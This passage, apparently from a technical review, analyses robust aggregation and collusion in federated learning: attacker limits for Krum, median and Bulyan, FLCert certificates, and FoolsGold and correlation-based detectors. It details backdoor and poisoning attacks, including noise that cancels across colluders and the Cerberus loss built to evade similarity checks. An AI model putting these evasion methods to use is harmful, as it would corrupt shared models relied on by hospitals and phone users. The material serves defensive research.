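| 5 | 21 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 16 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 1.23 |
| 20 | 6 | 1.17 | 0.84 | 2.27 |
| 24 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.43 | Above Krum's limit |

Two attackers have almost no effect on the median in any one round. Even if both send enormous values at the same end, they move the median by only one place among the honest values, or about 0.05 standard deviations, while the median of 50 honest clients already varies by about 0.18 standard deviations by chance. Over many rounds, chance errors partly cancel but a push in a constant direction doesn't, so the push would become the larger effect after about a dozen rounds. Even then, honest updates pull the model back more strongly as it moves away from its best value.

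Seriously damaging the median in a single round takes many more attackers. In the preprint's formula, increasing the number of attackers 12-fold, from two to 24, increases the shift 35-fold.

Krum differs in that going from one attacker to two matters more than going from two to ten. *A Little Is Enough* notes that against Krum, only a few attackers need to contribute estimates and only one needs to send the malicious update. In its CIFAR-10 test, corrupting 5% of the 51 clients (two or three) reduced accuracy under Krum by 33%.

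### How many attackers each rule tolerates

Each robust rule has a formal limit on the number of attackers, $f$, that it can tolerate among $n$ clients.

| Rule | Limit | Clients needed to tolerate two attackers | Most attackers among 10 clients | Most attackers among 50 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | None tolerated | Impossible | 0 | 0 |
| Krum | $n > 2f + 2$ | 7 | 3 | 23 |
| Median and trimmed mean | $n > 2f$ | 5 | 4 | 24 |
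| Bulyan | $n \ge 4f + 3$ | 11 | 1 | 11 |

*Brief Announcement* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues), the short published version of the Krum paper, describes the number of attackers Krum can tolerate as approaching half of all clients. But Krum's guarantee also requires honest updates to come from the same distribution and the true gradient to be long compared with their errors. With 50 clients, the gradient must be about 10 times as long as the typical error in an honest update if there are two attackers, 20 times if there are ten, and 120 times if there are 23. The guarantee is therefore likely to fail well before the number of attackers reaches the formal limit.

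The median's guarantee is weaker but needs fewer assumptions. If attackers make up less than half the clients, the median of each parameter lies within the range of the honest clients' values, whatever the attackers send. The same is true of the trimmed mean if the server drops at least as many values from each end as there are attackers. Neither method guarantees a useful model, since a value within that range can still push training in the wrong direction.

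#### Why Bulyan tolerates fewer attackers

El Mhamdi and colleagues designed Bulyan to stop attacks that hide a large change in one parameter. With $n$ clients, $f$ of them attackers, the server applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly until it has selected $n - 2f$ updates. Then, for each parameter, it averages the $n - 4f$ selected values closest to their median. If there are 11 clients and two attackers, it selects seven updates and averages three values for each parameter.

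Bulyan tolerates fewer attackers because its final use of Krum still needs $2f + 3$ updates to choose from, and honest clients must form a majority of those selected. In return, the result stays close to honest values on every parameter. If honest updates come from the same distribution, as is usually assumed, the expected gap is at most a constant multiple of the normal variation in one parameter. On MNIST, nine attackers among 39 clients defeated Krum and GeoMed but not Bulyan.

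However, attackers can stay within this gap. In the CIFAR-10 test from *A Little Is Enough* described earlier, the attack reduced accuracy under Bulyan by 52%. Bulyan's first step can increase such attackers' influence. If 12 of 51 clients (24%) are attackers and Bulyan selects all of their updates, they supply 12 of the 27 selected updates (44%).

#### Why most limits stop at half

A server that receives only updates can't tolerate attackers who make up half the clients. Suppose five clients send +1 and five send −1. The server can't determine which group is honest, because swapping their roles would produce the same updates.

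*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for an honest server that has its own trustworthy dataset. The method needs only one honest client besides the server and doesn't need to know the number of attackers. Its theoretical guarantee limits how far the result can be from the best model, so it doesn't ensure the accuracy that many honest clients could achieve together.

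### Attackers have to meet in the same round

When a server samples clients each round, a system can contain enough attackers to collude but rarely have them take part in the same round. For example, a server might sample 100 of 10,000 clients per round, the scale of one of Mouri and colleagues' experiments, and train for 500 rounds.

| Attackers among 10,000 clients | Average number per round | Rounds with at least one | Rounds with at least two | Expected rounds with at least two, out of 500 |
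|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 9.6% | 0.4% | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 63% | 26% | 132 |
| 1,000 | 10 | Nearly all | More than 99.9% | 500 |

Ten attackers could control a plain average in almost one round in ten, because a single attacker in a round is enough. If an attack needs two attackers in the same round, those ten could carry it out in only about two of the 500 rounds. It would take about 170 attackers, or 1.7% of all clients, for at least two to take part in half the rounds.

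Sampling can also put more attackers in a round than a rule tolerates. *DROP* (2025), a defence against poisoning, models the number of attackers in a round with a binomial distribution, which is accurate when the server samples a small part of a large population. If 20% of all clients are attackers and the server samples 100 clients, the chance that at least half of those sampled are attackers is less than one in a billion. If it samples only ten, the chance is about 3%, or about 16 rounds in 500.

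The margin is smaller for Bulyan, which tolerates at most 24 attackers in a round of 100. If 20% of the population are attackers, a round contains 20 on average, but about 13% of rounds would contain 25 or more. An operator therefore has to set $f$ above the expected number of attackers, and the guarantee applies only to rounds with at most $f$ attackers.

### Bounds that count attackers and ignore what they send

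The limits above concern updates. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) instead calculates how many attackers can take part without changing the prediction for a particular input. The server trains many separate models, each on a random group of $k$ clients, and chooses the prediction by a vote among their outputs.

If $m$ of the $n$ clients are attackers, the share of possible groups that contain at least one attacker is

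$$q = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

In the worst case, every model trained on such a group switches from the winning answer to the runner-up. The winner's share then falls by $q$ and the runner-up's rises by $q$, so the answer is safe if the winner's original lead is greater than $2q$. With 1,000 clients, groups of ten and 20 attackers, $q$ is about 18%, and the lead must be at least 37 percentage points, which a vote of 70% to 30% meets but 65% to 35% doesn't.

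Even a unanimous vote can't protect against more than 66 attackers in this example. Cao and colleagues also prove that nobody can improve the bound without assumptions about how the individual models learn.

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the system classifies correctly and whose answer no attack by up to $m$ clients can change. On MNIST, with 20 attackers among 1,000 clients and 500 models each trained on a group of ten clients, certified accuracy was 88%. The server trained models for only a sample of the possible groups, so this certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

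#### One group for each client

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *FLCert*, add a version that puts each client in exactly one group, based on its user ID. An attacker can then change at most one vote. If $n_y$ models vote for the winner $y$ and $n_z$ for the runner-up $z$, the answer is safe against

$$m^* = \left\lfloor \frac{n_y - n_z - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

attackers, where $t$ is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. Suppose 351 models say that an image shows a seven and 149 say that it shows a one. If ties go to the lower digit, 100 attackers can't change the answer, but 101 might be able to produce a tie and change it.

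With 500 groups, FLCert achieved a certified accuracy of 81% on MNIST when 100 of 1,000 clients were attackers. Each model trained on about two clients' data, which was enough to classify simple images of digits.

These certificates hold even if the attackers collude and know everything, and they don't require clients to have similar data. If clients' data differ a lot, though, the models may disagree more, which shrinks the lead and the number of attackers the system can tolerate.

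The number of groups also limits how many attackers a certificate can cover, which makes it less useful for a large service. With 500 groups, no answer can be certified against more than 250 attackers, however many clients there are. That is a quarter of 1,000 clients but only 0.025% of a million. Certifying an answer against attackers who control 1% of a million phones would take at least 20,000 groups, each with its own model, even if all the models always agreed.

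A certificate also protects only inputs where the winning answer leads by enough votes. *Not All Edges are Equally Robust* (2025) tested an attack on FLCert with CIFAR-10 and reported an attack impact, its measure of damage, of 83% with 10% malicious clients and 87% with 20%. This is consistent with the theorem and suggests that the lead was too small for the certificate to apply on most of these harder images.

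### Recent attacks with few clients

Some recent backdoor attacks, which make a model misbehave only when an input contains a trigger, also need few clients. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents attacks against 13 defences in a system with 20 clients. Every defence failed against four attackers or fewer, and some failed against one.

The attackers knew the honest updates, the server's rule and its settings, and used this information to exploit a gap between two kinds of defence. Filters and robust aggregation stop updates that deviate a lot, while retraining the model on clean data removes backdoors that change it only a little. An attacker can therefore aim for a change small enough to pass the filter but large enough to survive retraining.

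Fenaux and colleagues combined the two kinds of defence to close this gap. Their three best combinations withstood every attack they tried, with up to eight attackers. The server needs clean examples for retraining, typically 2,000 in these tests, which is fewer than an average client holds. The results show that one attacker in 20 can be enough against a defence with a known gap, but not how many would be needed if attackers couldn't see honest updates.

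In larger systems, a small share of clients may be enough for a backdoor. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* reports that 0.5% of clients could plant a backdoor in the models of 15% of honest clients, with a success rate above 70%, despite robust training. The attackers' updates all push towards the same harmful model. When honest clients have very different data, their updates point in different directions and partly cancel, so fewer attackers can outweigh them.

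Adding attackers helped some methods less. The same study tested two older backdoor attacks on a text dataset with 5,600 clients, and the results differed only modestly between compromising 0.1% of clients (about six) and 1% (56).

The study also measures success for each client, because an average can hide severe damage to a minority. If its main result held in a service with 10,000 clients, 50 attackers could plant a working backdoor in the models of about 1,500 others, while the remaining 8,450 might notice nothing.

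## Whether acting together helps attackers or exposes them

Sending identical updates helps colluders get past Krum, which favours updates with close neighbours. Other defences treat close resemblance as a sign of an attack. They are based on the idea that attackers with one goal keep pushing the model in the same direction, while honest clients with different data push in different directions. These defences detect similar updates whether or not the clients sending them communicate. For example, two phones running the same malware can send similar updates without exchanging anything. Attackers who do communicate can agree to send different updates.

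### FoolsGold

*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) introduced FoolsGold, an early defence based on this idea. The paper first tested attacks on plain averaging. Ten honest clients each held the MNIST images of one digit, and each attacker held images of 1s labelled as 7s. With one attacker, the final model read 35.9% of 1s as 7s; with two, it read 96.2% as 7s. Only one honest client had correctly labelled 1s, so two attackers outweighed it.

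FoolsGold adds up all the updates that each client has sent so far and compares the totals in pairs. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two totals point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Length makes no difference, so attackers can't hide by making some updates longer than others. Let $c_{ij}$ be the similarity between clients $i$ and $j$, and $v_i$ the highest similarity between client $i$ and anyone else. An honest client may happen to resemble an attacker, so if $v_j$ is larger than $v_i$, the server multiplies $c_{ij}$ by $v_i / v_j$ when it scores client $i$. Each client then gets the weight

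$$\alpha_i = 1 - \max_j c_{ij}$$

The server divides all the weights by the largest one, replaces each rescaled weight $\alpha_i$ with $\ln\left(\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\right) + 0.5$, and clips the result to between 0 and 1. This turns rescaled weights below about 0.38 into 0 and those above about 0.62 into 1.

Suppose two attackers have a similarity of 0.98 to each other and 0.2 to the only honest client. FoolsGold first gives each attacker a weight of 0.02 and the honest client a weight of about 0.96, and the final weights are 0 for the attackers and 1 for the honest client. The last step, which reduces the attackers' weights to 0, matters when there are many attackers, because 990 attackers with a weight of 0.02 each would together count about as much as 20 honest clients. In one MNIST test, FoolsGold stopped 990 attackers who faced ten honest clients, but the attack succeeded when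 Fung and colleagues removed that step.

FoolsGold did worst against a lone attacker, whose updates resemble no other client's. Fung and colleagues therefore combined it with Multi-Krum, set to expect one attacker, and tested the combination against simultaneous attacks by a lone attacker and a group of five. The combination stopped both attacks, while each defence alone failed to stop one.

Comparing every pair of clients also takes a lot of computing resources in large systems, as *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) points out. Fifty clients make 1,225 pairs, but 10,000 make about 50 million, and the server has to store a history for each client.

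### Grouping clients by correlation

Ranjan and colleagues wanted to find colluders in fewer rounds and exclude them completely. Their server calculates the correlation between each pair of updates in a round:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\sum (\delta_i - \bar\delta)(\delta_j - \bar\delta)}{\sqrt{\sum (\delta_i - \bar\delta)^2 \, \sum (\delta_j - \bar\delta)^2}}$$

Here $\delta_i$ is client $i$'s update, $\bar\delta$ is the mean, and the sums run over all the model's parameters. They assume that for any attackers $p$ and $q$ and any honest clients $i$ and $j$,

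$$r_{ip} < r_{ij} < r_{pq}$$

Two attackers always resemble each other more than two honest clients do, and an attacker and an honest client resemble each other least.

Their first algorithm, MST-AD, treats the clients as points and the correlations as the strengths of the links between them. It goes through the links from strongest to weakest, keeping each one unless it would close a loop, until all the clients are joined in a maximum spanning tree. It then removes the weakest link in the tree, which splits the clients into two groups, and flags the group whose remaining links are stronger on average. The server leaves the flagged clients out of the global model.

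For example, suppose attackers X and Y have a correlation of 0.9. Among honest clients, the correlation is 0.5 between A and B, 0.45 between B and C, and 0.4 between A and C. Every attacker has a correlation of 0.2 with every honest client. MST-AD keeps the links of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.45, skips 0.4 because it would close a loop, and adds one link of 0.2 to join the two groups. Removing that last link separates the attackers from the honest clients. The remaining links average 0.9 for the attackers and 0.475 for the honest clients, so the algorithm flags X and Y.

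The second algorithm, Density-AD, looks for a tightly connected subset. It goes through the clients in turn and permanently removes each one whose removal raises the average correlation among those left. In the example, the average over all ten pairs is 0.345. Removing A raises it to about 0.36, then removing B raises it to 0.43, and removing C leaves only X and Y, whose correlation is 0.9. The algorithm then flags whichever group has the higher average, the removed clients or the remaining ones, which again is X and Y.

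Ranjan and colleagues prove that if the inequality holds, MST-AD finds all the attackers and flags nobody else. They don't prove this for Density-AD. The theorem sets no limit on the share of attackers because the inequality assumes that attackers are more similar to each other than honest clients are. Without that assumption, a server normally can't tell from updates alone which half of its clients is honest.

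### Evidence for the inequality

The evidence comes from one experiment on Fashion-MNIST with 50 clients, a quarter of them attackers. The correlations mostly followed the assumed order, but Ranjan and colleagues acknowledge that some pairs did not.

MST-AD can tolerate some exceptions. If the correlation between A and C in the example were 0.1, the inequality would fail, but the tree and the result would stay the same. The method requires only that the links holding each group together are stronger than any link between the groups.

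One unusual honest client can violate this weaker condition too. If an honest client D joins and its correlation with every other client is 0.1, D's link becomes the weakest in the tree. Removing that link isolates D and leaves the other five clients together. If a single client's average counts as zero, the group of five has the higher average, so MST-AD flags all five and the server keeps only D's update. Non-IID data makes such clients more likely.

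The results also show that the inequality often failed early in training. The theorem guarantees that MST-AD finds every attacker in any round where the inequality holds. On MNIST, MST-AD usually took about ten rounds to first find them all, so the inequality must have failed in each earlier round. With 25% attackers on Fashion-MNIST, the same setting as the supporting experiment, MST-AD didn't find them all until round 29 of 30. Early on, all clients are probably learning the same basic features, which would make attackers and honest clients harder to tell apart.

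### Results with up to 70% attackers

Ranjan and colleagues tested both algorithms with 50 clients. The attackers among them swapped two labels and then trained normally. The table gives the percentage of targeted images that the model misclassified, first for MNIST and then for Fashion-MNIST.

| Attackers | MST-AD | Density-AD | FoolsGold | Plain averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (10%) | 0 / 3 | 0 / 3.5 | 0 / 4.52 | 0 / 2.5 |
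| 15 (30%) | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1.67 | 0 / 0.84 | 1.67 / 2.3 |
| 25 (50%) | 0 / 1.1 | 0 / 0.81 | 3.4 / 43.2 | 25.1 / 82.5 |
| 35 (70%) | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0.57 | 100 / 76.3 | 96.39 / 71.65 |

With 35 attackers, the attack on MNIST succeeded almost completely against plain averaging and failed completely against both algorithms. With five attackers, it failed even against plain averaging. On both datasets, the attack's success rate against plain averaging was at most 6.6% when attackers made up 30% or less of the clients. The two algorithms therefore help only when attackers control about a third of the clients or more.

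FoolsGold failed against 35 attackers after succeeding against 990 in an earlier test, and differences between the tests may explain why. In the earlier test, each attacker held only 1s labelled as 7s, while Ranjan and colleagues' attackers held varied data with mostly correct labels. *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings* (2020), the published version of the FoolsGold paper, calls attackers with identical data "clones" and those with different data "act-alikes", and its defence is aimed mainly at clones. Ranjan and colleagues also trained for 30 rounds instead of 3,000, which gave FoolsGold less history to compare.

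The two papers' results agree where their tests are most alike. Fung and colleagues also varied how much the clients' data overlapped, with five attackers among 15 clients, and the attack succeeded at most about 1% of the time. In Ranjan and colleagues' tests, FoolsGold kept the attack's success to about 1% or less when 35% of clients were attackers. Ranjan and colleagues attribute its failures at higher shares to wrongly removing honest clients, which gives the attackers more influence.

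### Why the algorithms need two attackers

Ranjan and colleagues caution that their algorithms may not detect an adversary who acts alone. Working through the published steps of MST-AD suggests a worse outcome, in which the server discards the honest clients and keeps the attacker. The paper reports no test of this case.

Suppose X is the only attacker in the example. The tree contains the honest links of 0.5 and 0.45 and one link of 0.2 to X. Removing the weakest link isolates X, leaving it with no links to average. The algorithm doesn't define the average for a single client, but if that average counts as zero, the honest group's average of 0.475 is higher. MST-AD therefore flags A, B and C, and the next global model depends on X alone. The same happens in larger systems if the attacker has the weakest link and the honest clients' correlations are positive.

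If there are no attackers, the tree contains only A, B and C. Removing the link of 0.45 isolates C, and the algorithm flags A and B. MST-AD always flags one of its two groups, even when every client is honest. Density-AD also always chooses one of two groups. In the example with one attacker, it flags at least two honest clients and keeps X.

This is a serious problem when the server samples clients. If 100 of 10,000 phones are attackers and the server picks 100 phones per round, about 74% of rounds contain one attacker or none. Without another safeguard, MST-AD would discard honest updates in all of those rounds. The server could require the flagged group's correlation to exceed some threshold before discarding its updates, but to set that threshold it would have to know how similar honest clients' updates normally are.

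If two of twenty hospitals collude and all twenty take part in every round, the algorithms have more information to use. But the operator would have to know that there are at least two attackers before switching one on.

### Working together to look different

Attackers don't need to communicate to push in the same direction, but communication can help them hide that they are doing so. Fung and colleagues tested a pair that adds opposite noise to two harmful updates. If both attackers want to send $a$, they send

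$$a + \zeta \quad \text{and} \quad a - \zeta$$

For example, with $a = (1, 0)$ and $\zeta = (0, 1)$, the updates are (1, 1) and (1, −1). They are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0, but they add up to (2, 0), as if neither attacker had added noise.

Adding noise that cancels across two attackers' updates defeated FoolsGold on MNIST when FoolsGold compared all the parameters. The attack failed when FoolsGold compared only the most influential 10% or fewer, because the attackers had put their noise in parameters that hardly affected the model, such as those for the black borders of the images. When FoolsGold used only 1% of the parameters, honest clients began to look like colluders and accuracy fell. In principle, attackers could put the noise in important parameters too, since it would still cancel as long as the server gave both updates equal weight.

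The trick would also break MST-AD. If X and Y each add noise equal in length to their original updates, their correlation with each other falls from 0.9 to about 0, and their correlation with honest clients falls from 0.2 to about 0.14. Weak links then connect both attackers to the honest group. Removing one of these links isolates one attacker, and the algorithm flags every other client.

Fung and colleagues devised another attack in which attackers track how similar their own histories are, sending harmful updates only when the similarity is below a threshold and noise otherwise. Based on a test with two attackers, Fung and colleagues estimated that a threshold of 0.01 would require at least ten attackers for each honest client with opposing data. Plain averaging requires only slightly more attackers than opposing clients, so FoolsGold doesn't stop this attack but increases the number of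 attackers needed about tenfold.

#### Cerberus

Lyu, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning with Cerberus*, designed a backdoor attack in which colluders deliberately reduce the signs that defences look for. In each round, the attackers adjust the trigger so that the current model can learn it with only small changes. Each attacker then trains its model $h_i$ to minimise

$$\text{training loss} + \lambda_1 \sum_i \lVert h_i - h_i^{\text{clean}} \rVert + \lambda_2 \sum_{i,j} \cos(h_i, h_j)$$

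The first term is the training loss on normal images and images with the trigger. The second term keeps each model close to the one the attacker would have trained without the backdoor, and the third penalises attackers whose models resemble each other. The attackers share their models through a common controller to calculate the third term.

The server selected 20 clients per round, of which at most four were attackers. Lyu and colleagues tested the attack against 13 defences. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the backdoor worked at least 81.8% of the time under every defence, and 91.48% of the time under FoolsGold. On a set of loan records, it worked 99.97% of the time under FoolsGold, while a simpler attack with a fixed trigger never worked. On CIFAR-100, however, the simpler attack worked 72.73% of the time under FoolsGold, so FoolsGold offered little protection there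 even against attackers who made no effort to differ from one another.

The third term contributed almost nothing to these results. Removing it lowered success against FoolsGold on the loan records only from 99.97% to 99.96%, while removing the adjustable trigger lowered it to zero. This is possibly because the term compares whole models, which all start each round from the same global model, whereas FoolsGold compares updates. The term also had a very small weight, 0.0001. Cerberus is therefore good evidence that colluders can evade similarity checks, but weak evidence that they need to exchange models to do it. Attackers who each adjusted their own trigger might do as well without exchanging models, but Lyu and colleagues did not test this.

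### CollaPois gives colluders a common target

*Cerberus* attackers try to look different, but those in CollaPois, the attack from *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*, all pull towards one model. The attacker pools the compromised clients' data, adds images with a trigger and a false label, and trains a Trojaned model $X$ on the mixture. In each round, every selected attacker $c$ sends

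$$\psi_c\,(X - \theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the current global model and $\psi_c$ is a random number, between 0.9 and 1 in the main experiments.

The random number is meant to make the attackers' updates harder to recognise, but multiplying an update by a positive number changes only its length. All the attackers' updates in a round therefore point in the same direction and have a cosine similarity of 1, which is the pattern FoolsGold is designed to detect. The study tested four defences, including Krum and a limit on update length, but not FoolsGold or Ranjan and colleagues' algorithms.

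Sampling may hide this pattern. One of the experiments, on handwritten characters, had 3,400 clients, of which 34 (1%) were compromised, and the server selected each client with a probability of 1% per round. It would select two or more attackers in only about 5% of rounds, so a server that compares updates only within a round would usually have no pair of attackers' updates to match. A server that keeps updates from earlier rounds could still notice that the attackers' updates point in similar directions.

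In that experiment, with 1% of clients compromised and no defence, the backdoor worked 91.25% of the time on average. On a text dataset with 5,600 clients, its success rate was 25.56% higher than the best rival's, in which each attacker trained on its own poisoned data. This suggests that sharing a target helps attackers. The Krum defence reduced the attack's success but also lowered ordinary accuracy by about 25% on average.

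With 0.5% of clients compromised, the backdoor worked 86.12% of the time on the most affected quarter of honest clients. It worked best on honest clients whose mix of labels resembled the attackers'. For the handwritten characters, the study reports seven attackers at this level, although 0.5% of 3,400 clients is 17.

The study also derives a formula for how many attackers are needed to outweigh honest clients in one round. The formula is unreliable when honest updates are widely scattered, because it replaces the cosine of an angle $\beta$ with $1 - \beta^2/2$, which is a good approximation only for small angles. If every honest update opposes the attackers' push and lies 80 degrees from its line, the formula requires about 2.6% of clients to be attackers, while the actual cosine gives about 15%. The experiments are better evidence than the formula that small groups can succeed. These groups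 probably succeed because their pushes add up over many rounds.

### When honest clients look like colluders

Similarity is a useful signal when attackers resemble each other more than honest clients do. But honest clients may also resemble each other, as when two clinics share patients or two phones belong to one household. Suppose that two of ten hospitals, all honest, have a similarity of 0.8 and every other pair has 0.1. FoolsGold gives the two similar hospitals a weight of 0 and the others a weight of 1, so the global model learns nothing from the two hospitals' patients.

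FoolsGold divides every client's weight by the largest weight, so it treats honest clients equally if they are all equally similar to each other. A lone attacker removes this protection. If ten honest clients have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0.2 to the attacker, their weights start at 0.2 and the attacker's starts at 0.95. After the remaining steps, only the attacker has any weight. Fung and colleagues' tests with overlapping data all had five attackers, so they didn't cover this case. In a test with one attacker on network traffic records, FoolsGold wrongly penalised an honest client for resembling the attacker.

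Larger training batches can also make honest clients' updates more alike. In the tests with fully overlapping data, honest updates differed because each client trained on small random batches. If the random part this adds to each update is as long as the part all honest clients share, two honest updates have a similarity of about 0.5. Using four times as many examples per update halves the random part and raises the similarity to about 0.8. An operator who increases the batch size to make training more stable may make honest clients look more like colluders.

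Attackers can be harder to detect when their data varies, because their updates are then less similar to one another. In XFED, for example, each attacker starts from an update trained on its own data, and Mouri and colleagues report that the attack bypasses eight defences.

All these checks require the server to read each client's update. Fung and colleagues therefore assume that the system doesn't use secure aggregation, which hides individual updates and reveals only their sum. Hospitals that adopt secure aggregation to keep patient data private from the server would have to give up these checks or find a way to run them on encrypted updates.
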